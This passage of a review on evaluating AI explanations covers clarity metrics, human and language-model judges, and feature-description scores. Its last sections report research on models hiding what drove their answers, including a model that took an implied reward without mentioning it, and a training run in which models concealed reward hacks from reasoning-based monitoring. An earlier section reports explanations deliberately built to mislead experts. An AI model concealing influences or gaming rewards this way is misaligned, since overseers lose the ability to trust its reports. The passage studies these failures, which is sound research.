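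A formula could include the reader as another input. The bank could list the terms that a given group knows, then count the terms in an explanation that are missing from the list. The "sound finances" rule would score 0 for loan officers and 1 for applicants. This would be better than counting syllables, but the bank would have to ask or test people to make the list, and the list would go out of date as they learn. The count would also miss mistakes by readers who know every word but misread how the parts fit together, as with the attributions. Scoring the completeness of examples had the same problem.

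Dembinsky and colleagues accept this limit in their review. They left general understandability out of their list of desired properties because it can't be assessed without people, and relevance to a particular user because they consider it too subjective to measure with a proxy. The lack of comprehension metrics therefore comes mostly from looking for metrics that work without readers.

### Other causes of the gap

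Vague definitions have made matters worse. Sovrano and colleagues define a criterion called exactness as how clear information is "in terms of pertinence and syntax", regardless of whether it is true. They say five of the measures in their survey assess it, including the unambiguity of rules, users' satisfaction and the distance between a counterfactual and the original case. A developer could raise any of these three without affecting the other two.

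A vague definition can't fully explain why clarity has no general metric. Researchers also disagree about what fidelity means, yet it has plenty of metrics. An unclear definition tends to produce many incompatible metrics, which is roughly what has happened with continuity, but that doesn't explain why none of the metrics covers comprehension.

Clarity may also lack a general measure because of who designs the metrics. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, researchers usually introduce a metric in the same paper as a new explanation method. For example, the paper that introduced BETA also defined Lakkaraju and Caruana's counts, and BETA is built to do well on them. Researchers in this position have good reason to measure what their own method is designed to provide, and less reason to look for a measure that works for competing methods. Sovrano and colleagues add that all the metrics in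 their survey had been tested by their own creators on very specific applications. This probably explains why the clarity metrics are so narrow. It explains less well why comprehension has no general metric, because most parsimony and fidelity metrics began the same way and some spread far beyond their original method.

### Explanations built to score well

A metric can also lose its value after people adopt it, as with the counterfactual programs that optimise the score used to judge them. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A program can improve its score without helping a reader. If it is rewarded for low overlap, it can add conditions until every group of people has its own rule. If it is rewarded for continuity, it can blur its explanations until they are nearly the same for everyone.

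Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built misleading explanations with a method of this type. They started with a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated rules to explain it. Their program optimised much the same scores as BETA, but they barred it from mentioning race or gender and rewarded it for including features that experts would expect, such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw this explanation than if they saw the model itself.

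Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match a model's every output and still mislead people about which features it uses. This is possible because other features can stand in for the ones the explanation leaves out. Their experiment shows that even experts can be misled by explanations with good scores for overlap, cover and fidelity. It doesn't show that pursuing clarity makes explanations worse, because the choice of features deceived the experts, not the optimisation for low overlap.

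Optimisation can spoil a metric for any property, though, so it doesn't explain why clarity in particular lacks metrics, and neither do vague definitions. Of these causes, only the need for a reader applies to comprehension but not to parsimony or most aspects of fidelity.

### No metric, no agreed metric and no validated metric

When researchers write that clarity lacks a metric, they may mean any of three problems, each with a different remedy: nobody has proposed a metric, researchers disagree about which one to use, or nobody has shown that any of them tracks what readers understand.

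The clarity of a single explanation has a metric only if the explanation consists of rules. For other kinds of explanation, such as two examples of typical refused customers, someone would have to invent a metric.

Researchers have many metrics for continuity but haven't agreed on one. Dembinsky and colleagues found 19 papers that measure it by comparing neighbouring cases, and 10 more that test whether an attacker can deliberately change an explanation or prediction. Definitions of a neighbour and measures of distance vary between papers, as does the choice to report the average or the worst case. That choice could reverse a ranking, since a method that is steady for most applicants but erratic for a few would do well on average and badly in the worst case. Sovrano and colleagues note that a 2020 report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC names continuity as a key measurement of explanation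 quality. Choosing one formula would make results comparable, but it would not show that steadier explanations are easier to understand.

Validating a measure requires experiments with readers. Flesch's formula has some validation, because he fitted it to how well schoolchildren understood passages in a reading test, but that evidence may not carry over to a refusal letter or a list of rules. Every measure of comprehension needs this step unless it involves readers directly, and even a questionnaire has to be checked against what people can do with the explanation.

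### Is clarity just a matter of opinion?

Clarity depends on the reader, but it is not just a matter of taste, and it is still worth trying to measure, because readers can be wrong about what an explanation means. An applicant who reads the bank's rules and predicts that a missed payment won't matter has misunderstood them, however clear they seemed. Markus and colleagues lean a little towards treating clarity as purely subjective when they describe experiments with people as less objective than formulas because the results depend on who takes part.

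Differences between readers can also be regular enough to study. Lage and colleagues, for example, found that new concepts slowed people down by almost the same amount in both of their settings. Such a result needs a description of the people it applies to, just as researchers report patients' ages in a drug trial. Part of clarity doesn't vary between readers at all, such as whether two rules contradict each other.

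The opposite view is that existing proxies are good enough if researchers use several together. Each trick described so far would fail at least one test, because "income mattered most" is false for half of the applicants and the decision tree is long. Dembinsky and colleagues also recommend combining complementary metrics, but say the metrics can't replace people's judgment of whether an explanation is accessible or helpful.

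It is easy to find an explanation that passes every test but doesn't help its reader. Suppose the bank tells all its applicants "We approve if K is 6 or more. We refuse if K is less than 6", where K is the model's score. The two rules have one condition each, never overlap, cover all eight applicants, and always agree with the model. The explanation is perfectly continuous because everyone receives the same one, and its words are short. But a refused applicant who has never heard of K learns only that the bank said no.

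This explanation would fail Markus and colleagues' condition that the reader must understand the features. But nobody can check that condition without knowing the reader, so anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that proxies are enough. Proxies are better suited to finding faults than to certifying that an explanation is clear. Two contradictory rules are likely to confuse almost anyone, and a developer can find and fix them before running an experiment. A poor continuity score is weaker evidence of a fault, because accurate explanations of the bank that switches from savings to income at 25 would also score poorly.

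## Testing explanations on people and on language models that stand in for them

If the bank had shown a few applicants its rules about K before sending the rules out, it would have found the problem within minutes. It could have asked the applicants for their opinion of the explanation, tested their understanding by seeing what they could predict from it, or measured whether it helped a loan officer make better decisions. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

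### Asking people what they think

Opinion is the easiest of these to measure. The best-known questionnaire is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues, which researchers often adapt to their own subject. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) drew on it in *Who Are You Explaining To?* to test medical explanations. People rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements such as "I understood the factors influencing the model prediction" and "The explanation increased my trust in the AI system". For mental effort, the researchers adapted a NASA workload questionnaire, with the statement "The explanation required too much effort to understand". The score for each quality is the average rating.

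The System Causability Scale is a similar questionnaire. Löfström and colleagues count both scales among the criteria for how well users feel they understand the system, its explanations and its interface. Users can be wrong about how well they understand. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it.

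### Testing whether people can predict the model

Tests of simulatability come in two forms. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. The score for either is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

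*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) gives the example of a film review classifier that rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants predicted the model's output after a program changed the text to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Three of six answers were right without explanations, and five of six were right with explanations from two of the methods, a gain of 33 percentage points. One of the methods, LIME, had listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words. Both words remained after the edit, and the output stayed positive.

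The subtraction matters because people can often guess. Always answering "refuse" is right for seven of the eight loan applicants, so even a perfect explanation could add only 12.5 percentage points. Hase and Bansal chose test items on which the model was right half the time, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. In forward simulation, they also tested people on cases other than the ones explained. LIME's explanations include the model's predicted probability, so an explanation of the test case itself would have given the answer away.

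The participants, 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions. Some predicted the outputs of the film review model. Others predicted the outputs of a model that used a table of facts about a person to judge whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one kind of explanation: LIME, Anchors, the most similar known case, a series of edits that would reverse the output, or a combination of all four. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output.

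| Explanation | Rating, income | Gain, income | Rating, reviews | Gain, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 | 4.78 | +1.0 |
| Anchors | 4.99 | +5.0 | 3.86 | +1.7 |
| Similar case | 4.20 | +1.7 | 4.45 | +3.7 |
| Series of edits | 4.61 | +5.3 | 3.85 | −1.9 |
| Combination | 5.10 | +0.3 | 4.47 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's gain of 11.3 points on the income data was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. When the researchers grouped the same answers by type of test, similar cases also produced a significant gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. But they made 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. No group took the test twice without explanations, so some of the gains could also come from practice.

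The combined explanation had the second-highest rating on the income data but hardly improved people's predictions. Ratings of individual explanations were also a poor guide to how accurately people predicted. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range is consistent with a modest link between ratings and understanding, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence of one.

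Their examples also suggest why good-looking explanations fail. Anchors explained one positive review by the single word "bittersweet". The edit replaced that word with "teary", among other changes, and the model's output became negative. The explanation didn't help here because it covered only reviews containing "bittersweet". Across all methods, 7 of 13 answers on this item were right, about as many as guessing would produce.

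### Testing decisions

People who can predict a model's outputs may still use it badly, as the experiments on apartment prices showed. Performance tests therefore score the decisions people make with the model's advice. Evaluators should report results separately for cases where the advice is wrong, because someone who accepts all the advice will do well with a model that is usually right. Löfström and colleagues call the ability to tell a model's correct outputs from its errors "appropriate trust" and propose it as the common measure for comparing explanation methods.

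Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used the same simulated AI to compare people's understanding, opinions and performance. The AI judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a given share of a plate's nutrients, and it was wrong on 6 of the 24 plates. Some explanations showed four plates that the AI rated as similar, and others listed the ingredients it had recognised.

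In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision from its explanation. The researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the real use of the system. In the other experiment, 102 people made their own decisions about the plates: 65 got AI advice with explanations and saw both kinds in turn, 19 got advice without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredients |
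|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust, 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Own decisions: trust, 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decisions: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decisions: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the experiment where people predicted the AI's decisions, 62% preferred the explanations with similar plates, while 63% of those making their own decisions in the other experiment preferred the ones with ingredients. The second group also trusted the ingredient lists more, even though similar plates helped them more in rejecting wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

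The evidence against proxy tasks is strongest for opinions, because the accuracy scores did not reverse. The proxy task showed no difference in accuracy between the explanations, so it missed one that appeared when the advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention is the cause, since people have to study an explanation to predict the AI but can skip it when they make their own decisions. They also had 11 people think aloud while making the decisions, which forces people to pay attention, and eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. This fits their suspicion, but the group was small and mostly graduate students.

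A single figure for accuracy would have hidden the difference in how people handled errors. The AI was right 75% of the time, so overall accuracy was

similar plates: 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% ≈ 74%

ingredients: 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% ≈ 73%

If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the ingredient lists would be the better explanation once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. At 95%, they would lead by 79% to 77%. The 83% figure is only a rough estimate, because the difference when the AI was right was not statistically significant. But it means that which explanation is better may depend on how accurate the model is.

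The explanations did not make people more accurate than the AI, either. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with only the AI's advice, and 74% with advice and explanations. The AI by itself was right 75% of the time.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Shymanski and colleagues tested whether people's opinions can be used to tell a useful explanation from an empty one. They call empty explanations "placebic", a term from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

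The experiment split 189 participants into three equal groups. They chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group saw only the answers. Another also received empty explanations, for instance that claiming at 70 would bring the person the most benefits in the long run. The third also received useful explanations, for instance that the person would live a long time and should claim later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help.

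The average error on the test was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Useful explanations were significantly better than empty ones. Compared with no explanation, they did not significantly reduce the average error, but they did significantly increase the bonus that people earned. The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error, so anyone who was wrong by four years or more earned no bonus.

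Despite this difference, the groups with useful and empty explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. This is less surprising given that two of the three statements they rated were about enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent".

People rated a second set of statements about whether the explanations had helped, for example by making the scenarios easier to understand. It was unclear whether these ratings differed between the two groups. Across both groups, people who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). Asking how an explanation helped therefore seems better than asking whether people liked it. But the ratings account for only about a tenth of the variation in errors. People also gave their ratings after seeing their test results, so those who had done well may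 have credited the explanations.

Opinions are still worth collecting. Applicants who find a bank's letters irritating may stop reading them, and a questionnaire can reveal that irritation.

### Language models as judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun asking language models for ratings instead. Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight questions, including how clear they were and how much they would help someone take the right next step. The full collection has more than 17,000 sets of ratings. For comparison, 48 people rated explanations of predictions about whether one telecoms customer would leave. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with GPT-5.4's.

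That figure is based on only four explanations, each with an average rating on eight questions, which gives 32 pairs of numbers. Much of the correlation could come from differences between the questions. Across the nearly 10,000 sets of ratings for explanations without charts, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 5.70 for clarity but only 3.03 for how well the explanation revealed the model's workings. If people also score the first question high and the second low, a program that gave every explanation the same eight scores would correlate well with their ratings, even though it couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

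The correlations for single questions avoid this problem, but each is based on only four pairs. They range from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for help with the next step, with clarity at 0.389. Four explanations put in random order would exactly match the human order one time in 24, so even a perfect correlation is weak evidence. Fleischhauer and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

GPT-5.4 also rated how closely each explanation reflected the task model's reasoning, although it couldn't run the model to check. SHAP received the highest ratings and LIME the lowest, and differences between methods accounted for about 87% of the variation. The prompt named the explanation method, so GPT-5.4 may have been repeating claims about the methods from its training data. Researchers could test this by hiding the names. For SHAP and LIME, the ratings barely correlated with a deletion score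 (−0.13).

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 people with 38 runs each of two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral-7.2B. Each person and each run classified an iris flower as one of two species, given its measurements and either a LIME explanation, some similar flowers or no explanation. They then rated five statements based on Hoffman's work, such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process".

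People and both models gave their lowest ratings when there was no explanation. GPT-4o also rated LIME explanations and similar-flower explanations differently on all five statements, while people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any. GPT-4o's ratings varied very little from run to run, so its 38 runs were more like one repeated opinion than the opinions of 38 people. The F statistic, which compares the variation between the three conditions with the variation within each, was between 21 and 30 for people and above 5,000 for GPT-4o.

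Explanations changed how accurately people classified the flowers but did not significantly change GPT-4o's accuracy, probably because it could classify them from the measurements alone. Wang and colleagues concluded that language models were not yet ready to replace human judges.

### Language models as test subjects

Researchers can also give a language model the same test as a person and measure what it does with an explanation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adapted five published experiments for 14 models that process both text and images. In three of the experiments, the models used explanations to improve a medical classifier, learn a rule from examples, or judge people's incomes with AI advice. In the other two, they rated how willing they would be to follow advice after a loan refusal or to watch a recommended film.

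Kenny and colleagues compare only the ranking of the explanations, because a stand-in can get every score wrong and still put them in the right order. Suppose applicants would score 60% on a test with one explanation and 50% with another, while a language model scores 90% and 75%. Its errors are 30 and 25 points, but the order is right. If it scores 90% and 92%, its errors are 30 and 42 points, and the order is wrong. The order is certain to survive if

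|error for A − error for B| < |human score for A − human score for B|

A language model standing in for people can still rank two explanations correctly when its errors differ greatly between them, if the difference favours the explanation that is better for people. Stand-ins should be most reliable when the explanations have very different effects on people. They are least reliable for choosing between two similar drafts, which is often what a developer needs to do.

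The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, ranging from 0.51 for loan advice to 0.76 for films. These averages make the agreement look stronger than it is, because the other three experiments ranked only three conditions each. Three conditions have six possible orders, and three of those have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct one, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would score at least 0.5 half of the time.

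An exact match is better evidence, since a random ranking would match only one time in six. Eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly in the learning experiment, six in the classifier experiment and four in the AI-advice experiment. That is 18 exact matches out of 42, where chance would give about seven. The models' rankings therefore seem to reflect something about how people respond, though models trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes.

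A researcher with a new explanation method would also not know in advance which model's rankings to trust. GPT-5 mini ranked the conditions correctly in all three of these experiments. Claude 4.8 Opus did so in two, but in the classifier experiment its ranking had a correlation of −0.5 with the human ranking.

Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human results, which Kenny and colleagues treat as exact. In the learning experiment, the three groups of people averaged 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, close enough that a repeat might put them in a different order. For the language models, about 100 runs were enough to recover 93% of the comparisons found in the full data, which shows that a model's ranking settles quickly but not that it is correct.

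Language models also fail as stand-ins when they don't need the explanation. In a version of the advice experiment that used short biographies, the models did so well unaided that explanations could barely help, much like GPT-4o with the flowers. As language models improve, this will probably affect more tasks, making the models worse substitutes for people who do need help. One solution is to make the task unfamiliar. The original learning experiment was about blood alcohol, which has a well-known formula, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it with invented data whose features had names like "x1".

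### Readers played by a language model

Researchers often tell the language model whom to imitate. Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate each explanation as a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user "with no technical background". The end user generally gave the lowest ratings. The sentence describing the role accounted for about 60% of the variation in the clarity ratings, while the explanation method accounted for about 11%.

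But the comparison with 48 people used GPT-5.4's average ratings across all four roles, and the people had no assigned role. It therefore did not test whether GPT-5.4's ratings in each role matched those of the people it stood in for, such as whether it rated explanations as real managers do when assigned the role of a manager.

Telling a language model to play a layperson does not remove its training on attributions. The model may use simpler words and give lower ratings without making a layperson's mistakes, such as taking the loan attributions as fixed points. It also simulates a typical layperson, while the bank's applicants differ widely. Kenny and colleagues divide the variation in people's responses into differences between people and changes within one person. Running a single prompt many times shows how much the model's answers vary, but there is no reason to assume they vary as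 people's do.

The best reply is that a simulated reader doesn't have to think like a person if it ranks explanations as people would. The bank could test a few explanations on real applicants and loan officers, then keep only the simulated roles whose rankings match theirs. This is a sensible use of role-play, but it requires real readers at the start, and the bank would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the language model or tried a very different kind of explanation.

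### Judges that prefer fluent writing

Language models write well, and as judges they may reward good writing even when the content is poor. Musicco and colleagues measured the quality of both writing and content for their system, XstrAI, which uses three language-model agents to plan, write and check explanations based on SHAP attributions. For each prediction about diabetes or stroke, it produces separate explanations for patients, clinicians and data scientists.

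Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 then ranked these texts against those of 11 simpler configurations. XstrAI's texts came first for patients and clinicians and third for data scientists. A separate check measured how often each text preserved the direction of the attributions, meaning whether a feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The score was about 70% for XstrAI's patient texts and 99% for patient texts from a single prompt, yet the three models ranked XstrAI's higher.

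This doesn't prove that fluency misled the judges. Some of the missing directions may have been vague rather than wrong, and a patient may be better off with a simpler text. But the errors can be serious. One draft for a patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for predicting a stroke, although both had lowered the predicted risk. The checking agent caught this mistake, which a patient reading the draft could not have noticed.

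Language models also tend to favour text that they wrote themselves. Musicco and colleagues tried to avoid this by using Qwen and Gemma models as writers and models from other families as judges. But Google made both Gemma and one of the judges, Gemini 3.1, and all of these models could favour polished prose. The best solution is to measure fidelity separately and have the judges rank only the texts that pass. Researchers could also include some well-written but empty explanations, like those about Social Security, and discard any judge that doesn't rank them near the bottom.

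The three judges often disagreed about explanations for clinicians. The rank correlations between them were 0.23 to 0.33, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for the other two audiences. Musicco and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable clinical styles. It could equally mean that the judges' ratings don't reflect what clinicians need.

The human part of the study had 15 participants, five for each audience, who each rated six texts. The five "patients" were lay people without medical or technical backgrounds. Clinicians gave an average of 4.7 out of 5 for understanding and 4.1 for trust, while the lay readers gave 4.2 and 3.0. No participant saw texts from the competing configurations, so these ratings can't confirm the judges' ranking. Nobody tested whether the lay readers could say which factors had raised the predicted risk. Musicco and colleagues call the results preliminary.

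### What agreement with people is good for

A language model that reproduced human ratings perfectly would also reproduce their faults. The Social Security participants were as satisfied with an agent that gave empty explanations as with one that gave useful ones, so a model that matched their ratings would have rated the two agents equally. A correlation with people's opinions therefore supports predictions about opinions, but to support a claim about understanding, researchers have to compare the model with people's test results, as Kenny and colleagues did in some of their experiments.

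The strongest argument for using language models as stand-ins is that many experiments with people are too small to be reliable. Five readers per audience are too few to show which of a dozen drafts are better, while a language model can compare the drafts on hundreds of cases in a day. The bank could use several language models to reduce twelve drafts to three, then spend its money on properly testing those three with applicants. This could discard the best draft before any applicant sees it, so the bank should keep any draft on which the models strongly disagree. Fleischhauer and colleagues and Kenny and colleagues both recommend using language models in addition to human tests.

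A language model can rank two explanations correctly without showing whether a particular reader understands either one. Suppose 60% of applicants understand one letter and 50% understand another. A language model that ranks the first letter higher is correct, but four in ten applicants will still misunderstand that letter, and the ranking doesn't identify them. It also can't identify which patients or bank clerks will misunderstand an explanation. To find out whether a clerk understands the loan policy, the bank has to give that clerk a new case, such as an applicant with steady income, no savings and a clean record, and ask what the loan model will decide.

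## Measuring explanations of language models

Language models can be used to judge explanations of other models, but they also need to be explained. Explanations of language models are usually in words, and Dembinsky and colleagues found only two metrics in use for that format. Researchers who study how language models work internally have developed their own scores for descriptions of a network's parts. Other tests check the reasons a model gives for its answers.

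### Describing the parts of a network

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers search these for internal features, which are parts or patterns that become active on some recognisable kind of text. These are unrelated to input features such as steady income. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders, networks that split the activations into more features, only a few of them active at a time. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, so people can't describe them all by hand.

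The usual automated method has four steps:

1. Researchers run a large collection of text through the network and pick out the passages on which the feature is most active.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Another model reads the description and some new text, and predicts how active the feature will be on each word.
4. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activity. The correlation between the two is the simulation score.

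*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) notes that simulation can take a lot of computation and tends to favour broad descriptions. In detection, a simpler method, a model reads whole passages and judges whether each one fits the description. Researchers then check whether the feature was more active on the passages it judged to fit.

Both scores only measure when a feature is active, so they can be high for a feature that has no effect on what the model writes. An intervention score tests the effect directly. Researchers turn the feature up or down while the model is writing and measure how often the described topic appears. A description can therefore be right about what activates a feature but wrong about what the feature does.

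### What FADE calls clarity

FADE scores a description in four ways, one of which it calls clarity. To compute it, an evaluating model writes new passages based on the description alone. Researchers then measure the feature's activity on these passages and on random ones from ordinary text:

clarity = |2P − 1|

P is the share of pairs, each with one written and one random passage, in which the written passage activates the feature more. A score of 1 means the feature separates the written passages from the random ones perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't separate them at all. Because the score uses an absolute value, a feature that signals the described topic by activating less can also score 1.

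One feature that Puri and colleagues examined responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Suppose the evaluating model writes ten passages about belts and only one happens to use the expression. If the feature is inactive on the other nine and on all the random passages, and ties count as half, P is 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.55 and clarity is 0.1. With the full expression as the description, all ten passages would activate the feature and clarity would be 1. (The printed formula makes no allowance for ties. Taken literally, it would give a perfect score to a feature that was never active on anything.)

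Two other scores, responsiveness and purity, are forms of detection. The evaluating model rates whether the described topic is absent, partly present or clearly present in each real passage, and the researchers discard the passages where it is partly present. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the two remaining groups. Purity is the average precision. To calculate it, researchers rank the remaining passages from highest to lowest activation. At each matching passage, meaning one where the topic is clearly present, they calculate the share of passages so far that match, and then they average these shares.

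The difference between responsiveness and purity matters for features with several meanings. Suppose a feature responds equally to cricket and tax law, but its description mentions only cricket. Of 100 passages, the 20 that activate the feature most alternate between tax law and cricket, starting with tax law, and the other 80 are about neither. Responsiveness is 0.88, because cricket passages nearly always activate the feature more than the others do. Purity is only 0.5, because half of the 20 most activating passages are about tax law.

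The "belt" description scored well on both measures. The passages that strongly activated the feature did contain the word, and other kinds of belt were probably too rare in the sample to count against it. Clarity revealed the problem because the evaluating model had to write its own passages, and most passages one would write about belts would not use the expression.

The last score, faithfulness, is an intervention score:

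faithfulness = (best rate − rate with the feature off) ÷ (1 − rate with the feature off)

To compute the score, Puri and colleagues measure the share of the model's continuations that contain the described topic. They take the highest share at any setting of the feature and subtract the share with the feature off. If the topic appears in 2% of continuations with the feature off and 20% at the best setting, the score is 0.18. If no setting raises the share, the score is 0. Because the score uses the best of several settings, chance alone will raise it a little. The score also doesn't detect features that suppress a topic, and the researchers didn't check whether the altered model still wrote sensible text.

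### What FADE found

Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen features from a single layer of each model. The table shows average scores for Gemma 2, a small model from Google, and for two sizes of sparse autoencoder trained on it. "New" descriptions come from Puri and colleagues' method, and "existing" ones from Neuronpedia, a public collection.

| Features and descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
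|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, new | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, 16,000 features, new | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder, 65,000 features, new | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Autoencoder, 16,000 features, existing | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder, 65,000 features, existing | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Autoencoder features were purer than neurons, as intended, but had lower clarity. Puri and colleagues think a larger autoencoder splits topics so finely that it is hard for the describing model to state exactly what a feature responds to. Many descriptions, such as "belt", were roughly right but too vague to produce text that activated the feature.

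The new descriptions scored higher than the existing ones on clarity, responsiveness and purity, which shows that part of the problem was in the descriptions, not the features. But Puri and colleagues had used FADE to refine their method's prompts, so the method had an advantage on this test.

The gap in faithfulness between neurons and autoencoder features is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from stronger interventions on the features. The researchers multiplied each neuron's existing activity, which changes little if the neuron was nearly inactive, but for features they used multiples of the highest activity seen in the data.

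Puri and colleagues took existing descriptions of neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 and selected the 10% with the best simulation scores. These descriptions were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. A developer who kept only the descriptions with high simulation scores would therefore keep many that mention just one of a neuron's several meanings.

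A method that derives its descriptions from the words a feature makes more likely had the opposite strengths. It scored 0.29 on faithfulness, compared with 0.21 for each of the other three methods, but its clarity score of 0.38 was the lowest. This is expected because the method uses no information about what activates the feature.

All four scores also depend on the evaluating model. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the topic and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing the topic. These figures don't show how often people would agree with either model.

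### A score for clarity without a reader

Researchers compute FADE's clarity without a person reading the description. The description "belt" scores close to 0 even though anyone can understand it, and a description in Latin could score 1 if the evaluating model knew Latin. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) applies the same four scores to descriptions written in a structured language, and the calculation works as well as it does for sentences.

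FADE's clarity also differs from what Markus and colleagues meant by clarity. They require a single rationale, while Puri and colleagues allow a feature to have several unrelated meanings if the description covers them all, so a description like "cricket or tax law" could score 1. FADE's score is closer to a measure of fidelity, because it tests the description's claim about what activates the feature. It is a sensible measure of whether a description is precise, but it doesn't fill the gap in metrics for how well people understand an explanation.

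### When a model explains itself

People more often read a model's own account of its reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and chatbots will also give reasons afterwards if asked. These accounts are easy to read, but the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, so they may not match the computation that produced the answer.

To test an account, researchers add something to the input that they expect to influence the answer, and run the model with and without it. If the answer changes, they know one real influence and can check whether the account mentions it:

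mention rate = accounts that mention the influence ÷ answers that the influence changed

Suppose the bank replaced its loan formula with a language model that writes a reason for each decision. A tester takes some refused applications and adds a note that the applicant is a friend of the branch manager. If 40 refusals become approvals and only 10 of the 40 reasons mention the note, the mention rate is 25%. The other 30 might mention steady income instead, and a reader would wrongly expect these applications to be approved without the note.

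Longterm Wiki, an online reference, also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, mentioned hints 25% of the time in tests of this kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case with Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers asked the model for a random odd number, it always gave one until they added a line of code to its instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward. It then almost always gave an even number, and it never mentioned the reward. The researchers call its behaviour on this prompt brittle, so the case is better evidence that such omissions happen than of how common they are.

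A high mention rate would not prove that an account is true, because the test covers only the influence the tester planted. The model could mention the manager's friend and still misdescribe how it weighed income against savings. A low rate is more informative, because it shows that readers can't rely on the account to reveal that kind of influence.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google has published figures on how training can make written reasoning less truthful, in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The figures concern reward hacks, which are shortcuts a model takes to get a good grade without doing the task properly. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model's training, a penalty for these shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written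 reasoning.

During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was hacking much less.

If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 112 to about 459, while openly mentioned ones fell by 10%, from 888 to about 801. The use of hacking terms fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model began mentioning a hack once instead of discussing it at length. Counting suspicious words is therefore a poor way to measure how many hacks the reasoning discloses, and a worse way to measure how many took place.

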